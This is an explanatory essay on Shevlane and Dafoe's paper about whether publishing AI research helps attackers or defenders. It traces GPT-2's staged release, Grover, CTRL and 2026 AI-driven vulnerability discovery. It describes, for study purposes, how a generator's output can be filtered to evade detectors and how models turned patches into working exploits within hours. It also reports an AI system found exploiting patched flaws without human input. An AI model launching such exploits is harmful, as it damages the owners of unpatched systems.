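# Shevlane and Dafoe on whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders

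## 2019: the GPT-2 dispute and the rules borrowed from computer security

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) is a short paper by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who both worked at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. It examines whether publishing research that could be misused helps attackers more than defenders. They argue that this depends on the field, and that AI researchers had borrowed their rules from computer security, where openness is easier to justify. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will enable more misuse than it prevents in a significant fraction of cases.

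### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

A dispute over one language model prompted the paper. On 14 February 2019 the AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue for a page in fluent and more or less coherent English. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that anyone needs to run the model. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the weights, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and abuse. It instead published a technical paper and a much smaller model of 124 million parameters, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

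OpenAI acknowledged in the same announcement that some researchers could already reproduce the model. It argued only that withholding the model would limit who did so first and give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences. It added that it was not sure the decision was right.

Opinion quickly split over OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, defended the decision on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to generate. EFF, a digital-rights group, took no side on the withholding but thought OpenAI had handled it badly, and warned of the risks of hinting at dangers without backing the hints up. Within a day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made the case for release on the site fast.ai. Its title already borrowed from computer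 security, where a "zero-day" is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the software's maker knows about it.

OpenAI did not describe a schedule until May, when it released a model with 355 million parameters and called its policy "staged release". Under this policy, it would release a family of models gradually, with time after each step to look for harm. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the February stance. OpenAI released the model with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it published text samples from all four sizes so that outsiders could work on detecting the output of models they did not have. It also partnered with research groups at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, which studied the models before the full release.

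### What OpenAI found by November

The Cornell group asked people how credible they found GPT-2's news stories. At the final release OpenAI reported an average score of 6.91 out of 10 for the full model, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million version. OpenAI took the small gap between the top two as a reason to go ahead. That is fair as far as it goes, but a release in steps makes such an argument easy to come by, because the developer compares each model with the one it has just put out. In August the evidence had pointed the other way. OpenAI then reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, and it wrote that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models. (A person had picked the samples in that earlier test. The later scores came from an automated process,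 which is closer to how a spammer would work.)

The Middlebury group trained GPT-2 further on four sets of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) and showed that it could produce synthetic propaganda for each. OpenAI, however, had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it monitored public forums, including ones with a history of organizing disinformation. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the full report on the release, describes some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no accompanying code or documentation. The people discussing misuse mostly did not understand the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May, which the report attributes to fading press attention.

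This is decent evidence about amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues concede that they had no good view of criminal groups or states, which do not plan on public forums. Since the people they were watching did not have access to the full model, nine quiet months could not show what would happen after its release.

OpenAI built a detector that recognized the full GPT-2 model's text about 95% of the time, but judged that too low for the detector to work on its own. In August it had estimated that a deployed system would need something like 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, because it would have to check so much human-written text. A detector that is wrong about one human-written post in twenty will flag 50,000 of them in every million. An adversary can also make the model's text harder to detect by training the model further. When OpenAI trained it on Amazon reviews and left an earlier, simpler detector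 unchanged, that detector's accuracy fell to 76%. OpenAI published its new detector while admitting that people could use it to practice evading detection.

A staged release also depends on nobody leaking or stealing the model before the last stage. Solaiman and colleagues observe that every additional partner makes a leak or a hack more likely. Neither cut the GPT-2 schedule short, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a later release that was cut short by a leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

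### Coordinated disclosure

"Responsible disclosure" is a term from computer security, where the practice is now usually called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program first tells the software's maker privately, so that the maker can write and distribute a patch, a change that removes the flaw. The finder publishes the details once the patch exists or after a set time, even if the maker has done nothing. The delay means attackers learn of the flaw later, and the deadline prevents the maker from keeping it secret indefinitely. The practice draws on a maxim that security specialists often repeat, that there is no "security through obscurity". A system is not safe if its safety depends on attackers failing to notice something.

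OpenAI borrowed delayed release and a private first stage from computer security, but it had no one to notify who could fix the problem. A software maker is told about a flaw early because it can remove the flaw. The four groups that worked with GPT-2 could measure how persuasive, biased or detectable its text was, but they had no patch to issue. By the end, OpenAI was also using the security maxim against relying on obscurity. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2 because motivated people could rebuild the model from what OpenAI had already described.

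Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that OpenAI and its critics both drew on ideas common in computer security, and that these ideas helped the critics more because they are easily used to argue for prompt and full publication. The teams that released language models after GPT-2 relied on them heavily.

### Grover, CTRL and a replica of GPT-2

The clearest case is Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built to write fake news, so that they could study the threat from the attacker's side. Grover also turned out to be good at detecting its own articles. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), Rowan Zellers and colleagues argue that keeping generators private would leave defenders with little recourse. They released the smaller versions publicly and gave the largest to researchers who applied. More than 30 teams received it in the first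 months, and the researchers released it to everyone later that year.

Zellers explained the reasoning in *Why We Released Grover* (2019), another essay in The Gradient. He thought the danger was limited for the time being, because neither Grover nor GPT-2 could write a long article that stayed on message without a lot of human labor. He also thought replication was easy, because the largest Grover had cost about $35,000 and a serious adversary would spend more and build something bigger. Finally, he thought defense required release, an argument he took from threat modeling, the practice in computer security of studying the attacks an adversary might use. He thought that letting researchers query the model without giving them the weights would either fail to stop misuse or hinder defenders.

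The first two of these reasons were facts about the models of 2019, and Zellers expected the real danger to come from larger ones. The third is more general, and OpenAI disputed it. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that released generators help defenders, but replied that release also enables misuse and that defenses against it are imperfect. Their own results also weakened the premise. OpenAI built its best detector from RoBERTa, which classifies text rather than generating it, and this detector outperformed detectors of equal capacity built from GPT-2. Training it required samples of GPT-2's writing, which OpenAI could release, and had released, without the weights. The weights would still matter to a defender who wanted to know how GPT-2 wrote after an adversary had retrained it, so the Grover team's argument still applies in that case.

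Zellers did not think his team's procedure was good, because checking every applicant was slow and the team had made up the rules by itself. He wanted the field to agree on norms that would favor reproducible research and discourage people from releasing attacks before defenses against them existed.

CTRL came next, in September 2019. This model from the software company Salesforce had 1.63 billion parameters, slightly more than the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI was still withholding, and users could steer its style and subject with short codes. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, had earlier criticized OpenAI on the grounds that such models were not dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that when his own team published, he accepted that they were dangerous and argued that this was a reason for more openness. The post they attribute to him, Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional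 Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, explicitly compares this to "information security research", on the grounds that people who want to expose malicious uses and guard against them need to have the tools themselves. Socher had supported openness both times, for opposite reasons. That does not make his second argument wrong, but it suggests how readily the security analogy supplied a reason for publishing.

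Salesforce did take precautions. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) describe a review before release by experts at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and researchers together, and an exercise in imagining malicious uses. They attached a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force, and asked users to email them about how they were using the model. They considered restraint but rejected it, citing historical evidence that scientists' voluntary moratoriums do not work well for technologies with many uses.

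The most direct challenge to OpenAI came in August from Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling. They rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and put the weights online. *OpenGPT-2*, written with colleagues, estimates the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided, and reports results similar to OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. Gokaslan and Cohen reasoned that if two students could do this, many others could too, so withholding the model protected nobody. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe in an interview that people who disclose software flaws often wait only about a month, whereas OpenAI was taking many months.

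Gokaslan and Cohen's replication of GPT-2 in August 2019 proves less than they wanted. They adapted the code that the Grover team had published, kept most of its settings, and used the text encoder that OpenAI had released with its small models. GPT-2 was easy to copy partly because other people had already published so much. The actors whom OpenAI had seen discussing misuse could not have replicated the model, though they might have been able to download it.

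Others who replicated GPT-2 chose not to publish their versions. OpenAI had by then spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

The two students were right on the larger point that secrecy would not last, which OpenAI had never denied. OpenWebText, the dataset they assembled for the project, gained a new audience when chatbots became popular, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). By May 2024, anyone who rented the right server could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch for $20, as Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*. Withholding a model of this kind delays access to it, and the disagreement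 was about whether the delay was useful.

### The earlier work on offense and defense

Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to answer that without another analogy. They took their central concept from international relations, where the offense-defense balance means how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. The classic source is Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. The dilemma is that when one state arms to protect itself, its neighbors feel less safe and arm in turn. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, because every state has more to fear from the others and more reason to strike first.

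Dafoe had already worked on the offense-defense balance. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) measure it by dividing the defender's investment by the minimum an attacker must invest to expect a given degree of success, so a higher number means an easier attack. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment by both sides favors the attacker at first, because a thin defense leaves gaps, and later favors the defender, who has enough to cover them.

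On the question of publication, Shevlane and Dafoe turned to the legal scholar Peter Swire. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) starts with two contradictory slogans, the programmers' "no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships". He resolves the contradiction by separating how much a disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders, since either can be high or low independently of the other. He argues that secrecy works best against a first attack and poorly where attackers can probe a system easily and repeatedly and learn from each attempt, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software.

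In *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (2010), Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel asked when a government should publish information that terrorists could use, such as the weak points of commercial nuclear power plants. They thought the usual view that sharing any such information is dangerous had led governments to keep too much secret. In Shevlane and Dafoe's summary, the effect of publishing depends on how likely the terrorists are to know the information already, and on whether the government can use the openness to find and fix weaknesses it would otherwise have missed.

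Scholars of international relations had applied the idea of an offense-defense balance to technologies, such as the machine gun or cyberweapons. Shevlane and Dafoe apply it to knowledge. They define the balance for a piece of knowledge as how much it benefits attackers relative to defenders in a particular setting, so the same discovery can favor defenders in one setting and attackers in another.

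## 2020: what decides whether a publication helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe list factors that raise or lower what they call the security value of disclosure, which is the harm from misuse that a publication prevents minus the harm it enables. Researchers can apply the list to a whole field or a single paper, but its main purpose was to show how AI research differs from other fields.

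### What attackers gain

A publication gives nothing to an attacker who would have had the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. The attacker might discover the knowledge independently, depending on their skill and money. An intelligence agency that employs machine-learning researchers could probably train its own text generator, while someone who sends spam from home could not. Attackers also share discoveries with one another, so once one criminal works out a method and sells it on a forum, the buyers don't need the published paper.

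Attackers who lack the knowledge gain from the research only if they can understand and use it, an ability called absorption and application capacity. This capacity depends partly on receptiveness, or whether they will read and follow the research. For instance, a technical paper was of little use to the amateurs OpenAI saw discussing misuse of GPT-2. Capacity also depends on sufficiency, or how much of what an attack requires is in the publication. Working code that exploits a software flaw may be all an attacker needs, whereas a description of a training method leaves the attacker to find data, computers and engineers.

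The last part of this capacity is transferability, the ease with which people can turn defensive knowledge into an attack or the reverse. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a detection system, whose design an attacker can study to evade it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that attackers can also use tools that find software flaws. Even a patch can help an attacker, because the change shows where the flaw was. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study that included software flaws not yet public, therefore withheld the patches as well as the instructions for exploiting the flaws. It released anonymized results and aggregate analyses instead, which makes the tests harder for others to rerun.

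### The Goldilocks zone

The attackers who gain most from a publication are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone.

The zone is wider for some kinds of knowledge than for others. The paper's first appendix describes an "Einstein case", in which only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery. No attacker would have made it independently, so the zone extends upward to include even very capable adversaries. In the "script kiddie" case, named after the slang for novices who run attacks that other people wrote, the knowledge takes almost no skill to apply, so the zone extends downward to include attackers with little skill.

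An AI publication often contains several kinds of knowledge, each useful to different actors. A scientific insight helps highly capable actors who could not quite have had the idea themselves. Code matters more to less capable actors, since a strong team could rebuild it from the paper. Weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train the model. OpenAI kept GPT-2 from such people by withholding its weights, but this protection tends to weaken over time. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a paper published without code or tools often prompts further work that makes the research easier to apply.

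### What defenders gain

A publication can give defenders ideas for a defense or only alert them to a danger. Its value to them again depends partly on counterfactual possession, meaning whether they would have had the knowledge anyway. An alert is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and defenders do not know which one to fix, but it adds little when a technology has one obvious misuse. For example, defenders would have known without a paper that a program that writes fluent text could write spam. Defenders also differ in their ability to understand and apply research. The security team of a large website can turn a paper into a filter, but the volunteers who run a small forum probably cannot.

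Shevlane and Dafoe then add three factors that apply only to defenders. One is how many more people will work on a solution because of the publication. Researchers who publish an attack often assume that others will work on the defense, but *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field's incentives direct less attention to defense than to attack. The paper considers the objection that attacks should come first while researchers are still learning what the threats are, but this objection is weaker in areas such as adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), where researchers have spent years identifying and classifying attacks.

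Another factor is whether an effective solution exists. A small change can stop a login page from accepting unlimited guesses, but email lets strangers write to anyone by design, so no small change will eliminate spam. The balance also depends on whether defenders can detect an attack and whether detection is enough to stop it. A website can delete a fake review once it detects it, but detecting a missile does not stop it. Some attacks are powerful enough to overwhelm any defense.

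Finally, a solution has to reach the people who need it. The owner of a website can protect every visitor by changing its code once, while other fixes require millions of people to act. People install software updates fairly readily, but they are slower to replace the locks on their doors or change how they interact.

The more harm an attack could do, the more it matters whether publication mainly helps attackers or defenders. Publishing a flaw in Facebook, for example, has larger consequences than publishing one in a small website.

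### An invented example

Suppose that of 100 would-be attackers, 10 could discover a method themselves, 30 could apply it only if a paper described it, and 60 could not apply it even then. Without a publication, 10 attackers have the method. A paper that describes it enables the 30 in the Goldilocks zone, which brings the total to 40. If the researchers also release easy-to-use code, and 40 of the remaining 60 can run it, 80 attackers have the method, 70 of them because of the publication.

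Any defense the publication makes possible works against all of these attackers, including the 10 who needed no help. If every attacker would do the same amount of harm, publishing the paper alone leaves total harm unchanged when the new defenses stop 75% of it, because the remaining quarter of the harm from 40 attackers equals the harm from the original 10. If the code is published too, the defenses have to stop 87.5%. This break-even share is the number of newly enabled attackers divided by the total number who have the method after publication.

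Counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would get the method without the paper, therefore makes a large difference. If attackers already know the method, that is a strong argument for publishing. If the 10 discoverers would have passed the method to 20 of the 30 anyway, the paper newly enables only 10 people, and defenses that stop 25% of the harm are enough to offset the increase.

The break-even share also depends heavily on the assumption that all attackers do equal harm. If each of the 10 discoverers would do as much damage as ten of the others, the share falls to about 23% for the paper and 41% with the code. Shevlane and Dafoe's list does not separate attackers by how much damage they can do, so anyone using it for a real decision would have to add this distinction.

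Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest how researchers can make publication more favorable to defenders. Researchers can prepare defensive tools and favor those when deciding what to publish, which raises the share of harm that defenders can stop. Or they can share riskier material only with other scientists, which reduces the number of attackers they enable.

### When someone else will publish anyway

Attackers might also get the knowledge from another group's publication. In the arithmetic above, this would count the same as independent discovery, but Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to leave it out of the decision. They also exclude the related argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature, and tell researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

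The paper gives this rule only a few lines, but the argument for it is easy to supply. Suppose five laboratories have the same method and would all prefer that it stay private. If each publishes because it expects the others to, all five publish, and each prediction is right only because the others made the same one. The argument about small additions has a similar flaw. Twenty papers that each add a little can together give attackers something that nobody would have agreed to publish all at once.

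There were signs of this in 2019. Shevlane reports in his later doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, that the Grover team justified releasing its largest model partly on the grounds that other large language models were already public. Someone at OpenAI also told him that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release the full version of GPT-2.

Companies now reason in this way about safeguards as well as publication. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had safety policies that referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Such a policy could let a company weaken its safeguards because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues warn that the least responsible company could set the industry's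 standard, and that increases in risk that each look small could add up unnoticed. They find it hard to imagine an aviation regulator accepting lower safety measures from a company because a competitor had caused more deaths.

The rule depends on laboratories coordinating, which one laboratory cannot do alone. If a laboratory withholds a method that four others publish, it gives up the credit and prevents very little harm.

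Shevlane and Dafoe cite a blog post as a source for the argument they reject, but the post is more careful than that suggests. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley (2019), in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, describe a dinner at which AI researchers played the review panel of an imaginary company. They concede that withholding research may only delay similar work by months or years, and conclude that reviewers should consider what defenses the delay would allow. In a survey afterward, 20 researchers split between near-total openness, review before publication, and sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that any restrictions on openness should apply equally across the field, but this agreement did not give them a way to coordinate.

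Shevlane later explained why AI research is badly organized for withholding research. In 2020 one leading conference accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organizations. Over half of the papers came from universities, which have little power to stop researchers from publishing. Researchers' careers also depend on publishing. Because progress comes in small steps, published papers usually contain most of what someone needs to copy a new model. Other companies can also have reasons to encourage copying. Google gave free computing power to several of the teams that built models like GPT-2, and Shevlane thinks it wanted to show off its chips.

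Some developers still coordinated their releases. Shevlane calls the staged release of GPT-2 a partial success because it took four to seven months before an attacker could have downloaded a comparable model. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's schedule, even though AI21 thought the risk of fake news was overstated. Companies could coordinate more easily than universities because their managers can block a release.

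Connor Leahy held back his GPT-2 replica because of an argument much like Shevlane and Dafoe's. OpenAI had told him more about how people might misuse GPT-2, but he still leaned toward release. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the safety of very advanced AI, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. The researcher thought the important thing was to establish a norm of caution before more dangerous models arrived, and Leahy agreed completely.

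More recently, Anthropic has moved away from the field-wide rule. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem" and separates what the company will do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, but the problem could still be real. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research center where Shevlane and Dafoe had worked, points out that some of the industry recommendations used to be unilateral commitments. Anthropic has also made commitments aimed at following the recommendations when it is confident that other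 relevant developers are doing so.

Such a conditional promise is probably the best way to keep the rule defensible. The field-wide question is the right one for people who write norms, such as conference organizers, and for laboratories that others are likely to imitate. A researcher acting alone also has to estimate what withholding would achieve. Usually it achieves a delay, which is worthwhile only if defenders use the time or if attackers would otherwise do enough harm in the meantime. The rule also fails to distinguish two situations that seem importantly different. In the first, a researcher predicts that someone else will publish, but the prediction may be wrong, and restraint may help make it wrong. In the second, someone has already published, so withholding the same thing protects almost nobody.

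### Judging a line of research

In the paper's last appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe discuss how broadly to apply the framework. "AI" is too broad a category, since a lie detector and a robotic soldier pose different risks, and a single paper is too narrow, because later researchers may remove the weakness that made it seem harmless. They mention research on image generation, which people later used to put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. GPT-2 also seemed limited at first, and critics of OpenAI said its text was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation. Before the end of 2019, Grover and CTRL had begun to solve that problem by letting the user specify details such as a headline.

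Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging a paper by the family of models and methods likely to follow from it. This is sensible, but it makes the decision much harder, because almost any advance in AI will eventually contribute to something dangerous, as well as to many useful things and some defenses. Shevlane and Dafoe do not say in the appendix how far ahead to look.

### The limits of the framework

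The framework covers only intentional misuse, not accidents or wider effects such as unemployment or military instability. In another appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers could extend it to careless users, such as a biology laboratory with poor safety standards. Accidents differ from misuse mainly because researchers can often prevent them by fixing the technology. If a text generator tends to produce offensive material, for example, its developers can delay publication until they have solved the problem.

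The framework also leaves out the other benefits of openness, such as faster science, economic growth and more public control over research. A publication could increase misuse and still be worth it, so Shevlane and Dafoe describe their analysis as one input to deciding whether to publish.

Shevlane and Dafoe also do not measure any of their factors or say how much weight each should have, so two people can use the same list and reach opposite answers. They could agree, for example, that the availability of a defense is important but disagree about whether there is one. Rowan Zellers told Shevlane that Grover's detectors were a good enough solution for the time being, whereas OpenAI did not think its own detector was enough.

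Early readers argued online about whether such a framework would improve anyone's thinking. One worried that people would check boxes and pass on responsibility rather than think afresh about a new threat. Another replied that the list gave people a way to start on a vague problem, and that even a crude checklist was better than hardly thinking about the risks at all. This reader cited a surgical checklist that eight hospitals introduced in 2008, after which major complications fell by 36% and deaths by 47%. The comparison is generous to the framework, because surgeons can check most items on the spot, while nobody can do that with questions such as whether defenders will find a solution. But this also means it would be hard to complete the framework's list without thinking.

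The second reader also noticed that the paper never explicitly discusses global catastrophes or human extinction, and guessed that Shevlane and Dafoe had avoided the subject to keep a mainstream audience. The omission does not affect the list of factors much, because greater harm makes the net effect of publication larger without changing whether it favors attackers or defenders. It matters more when someone weighs that effect against the other benefits of openness, since faster science may justify slightly more spam but not a slightly higher chance of catastrophe.

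## The comparison of fields, the verdict on AI, and how both have fared

Shevlane and Dafoe apply their factors to several other fields before they turn to AI. They find publishing easiest to defend for software flaws. A patch is often easy to write, takes only weeks, and removes the flaw completely. It spreads easily because many programs update themselves over the internet. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a flaw without help, because new ones keep appearing and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. These factors make a reasonable case for publishing, at least after the software's maker has had time to prepare the patch.

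### Viruses, locks and centrifuges

For the other fields, Shevlane and Dafoe mostly ask whether a cheap and effective defense exists. Research on how to make a dangerous virus helps defenders if it leads to a vaccine or treatment, but some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine. Publishing is easier to justify when scientists could develop a treatment reasonably soon. The owner of an oil facility cannot simply block a drone's path, because the facility has many points worth attacking and a drone can approach each from many directions.

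Master keys are the most instructive case because someone applied the rules of computer security to them. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who came from that field, published a way to work out a building's master key from the ordinary key to a single door. He admitted that no simple measure would fully prevent this except replacing the locks with ones that have no master key. That would be expensive, because someone would have to do it by hand in every building, and it would mean giving up a useful feature. Locksmiths accused Blaze of being irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a clash between two cultures of disclosure, each with habits that suited its own field.

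Uranium enrichment is the extreme case. If scientists had published the engineering in the 1960s, it would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping either country protect its own. Some basic facts about nuclear weapons, such as the size of the explosion and the danger of fallout, do help with protection, but they reveal little about how to make one. Shevlane and Dafoe concede in a footnote that the spread of nuclear weapons can also deter attacks, because attackers then fear retaliation. Their framework has no obvious place for this, since deterrence can prevent harm without any defense.

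They also warn that a field's stock phrases carry its assumptions. Telling users about a danger so that they can "make decisions for themselves" sounds empowering in computer security, where users can usually install an update, but it is less empowering for people who have no good options.

### Three arguments about AI

AI automates activities that normally take human intelligence, so an attacker can use it to stand in for a person on the phone, by email, on social media or at an online poker table. These attacks often exploit ordinary social habits. In 2019, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone and trick a company into sending them money. People treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking. The habit is useful and deeply ingrained, and no software update can remove it. Some AI researchers had proposed simply warning society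 about fake text. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that constant suspicion is a burden and may lead people to distrust true information.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that many cases will have a technical, institutional or behavioral remedy. They claim only that social weaknesses are, on average, harder to fix than software flaws.

Detecting the AI instead of changing the habit is a common answer to this argument, but detection may be difficult or impractical. The team behind Grover, the fake-news generator, ran Grover's articles through a detector and kept only the ones it missed. Those articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker who has the detector can do the same filtering, which Shevlane and Dafoe count as a reason not to give detectors away. Even a good detector may be impractical. To catch a cloned voice, a telephone company might have to monitor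 private calls, pay for a great deal of computing, and put up with false alarms about ordinary conversations.

The last argument is about what attackers and defenders would know without the publication. Some states can probably rebuild a model from a paper, but Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging by the most capable attackers alone, since many others have less talent and computing power. Far fewer attackers could have come up with the paper's idea themselves. Defenders are sometimes companies like Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and may well have had the idea already, so the publication may give them little. This seems right about Facebook, but it does not extend to smaller defenders, who depend on what others publish. The argument also assumes that large companies look for defenses as eagerly as outsiders would.

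Shevlane and Dafoe "tentatively argue" that the security value of publishing AI research "will be net negative in a significant fraction of cases", and they expect this to be more common in AI than in work on software flaws. Either claim could turn out to be right without the other, because the comparison also depends on how well people can fix software. They call their analysis preliminary. It rests on reasoning and a handful of cases, and they do not estimate how large the fraction is.

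### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

In 2026 AI models began finding software flaws much faster than people could deal with them. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 in its monthly update in July.

The best public record of what happens after flaws are found is a dashboard from Anthropic (2026). The company uses its Claude models to search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about 12%.

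Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some are probably false alarms. Even if all the unchecked reports are excluded and every known patch fixed one of the 1,862 checked flaws, the share patched rises to only 34%. Many reports are also recent, and maintainers normally get 90 days before Anthropic publishes the details. Anthropic probably misses some patches because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. However, a flaw counts as patched once the project releases a fix, even if few users have installed it.

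Anthropic gave similar explanations in May, when maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 most serious flaws it had reported. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its program that gives selected defenders early access to its Mythos Preview model, predicted that many more patches would soon arrive. Many did, but new reports arrived faster. Some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down. The November figure covers flaws of every severity, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

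Checking a vulnerability report usually takes longer than writing the patch. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he says that assessing one report takes hours to days, and that the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the flaw. Checking can be automated in part, or at least moved to someone else. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. So Shevlane and Dafoe were right that patches are usually easy to write, but in 2020 they had no reason to consider what would happen if thousands of reports arrived at once.

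Installing patches in a hurry can also cause problems. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed an outage at the National Security Agency on systems that did not restart properly after patching. A senator's office said in *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) that botched patches had also contributed to outages at banks. The evidence for the banks is weaker, since JPMorgan Chase described its problem only as a software bug. But Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, so its patching was neither cheap nor automatic.

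### From patch to attack in hours

Publishing a patch also starts a race between attackers and the users who need to install it, because the patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Turning a patch into an attack used to take skilled people days or weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how quickly Anthropic's models could do it with 18 security patches for the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced its first working attack in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. The fixes had typically been visible in Mozilla's public code for 19 days before users received them.

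Mythos Preview again produced eight working attacks, this time from 21 flaws in Windows, whose source code is secret. The average cost was about $2,000. Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in an organization.

The attacks took place in laboratory conditions. The Firefox attacks worked against only one component of the browser, and the Windows attacks started with access to an account on the machine. A real attacker also has to find targets, reach them and avoid detection. Anthropic's publicly available models did much worse, even with their safeguards off. The best managed two of the Firefox attacks and none of the Windows ones.

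Outside the laboratory, the security analyst Himanshu Anand used a language model to turn a patch for the web framework React into a working attack in 30 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that by November, Google and its security firm Mandiant had found an AI system that exploited patched flaws without human input.

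Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, which Kutscher (2026) summarizes, estimates that in 2025 attackers exploited flaws on average seven days before a patch existed. In 2018 the average was 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. This change is less relevant than it looks, because attackers who strike before a patch exists cannot have learned about the flaw by reading the patch. Mandiant also did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

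Under the 2020 framework, these developments support opposite conclusions about how soon to disclose a flaw. Anand was the eleventh person in six weeks to report one flaw in an online store, and third parties broke a five-day embargo on a Linux flaw within hours because they had found the same kind of flaw themselves. If attackers are that likely to find a flaw anyway, keeping it secret protects fewer people, which favors telling everyone sooner. But if attackers can turn a patch into an attack within hours, telling everyone does more damage wherever the patch arrives late. This is a particular problem for open-source projects, which usually write their fixes in public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build attacks from such public clues while the embargo is still running.

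Defenders who control their own code have done better. Anthropic reported in May that its customers had used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributed the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, without having to notify volunteers and wait for them. The count is Anthropic's own, for its own product, and does not include the flaws those companies left open. Mozilla also fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox after testing Mythos Preview, and moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

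### Whether AI is better at attack or repair

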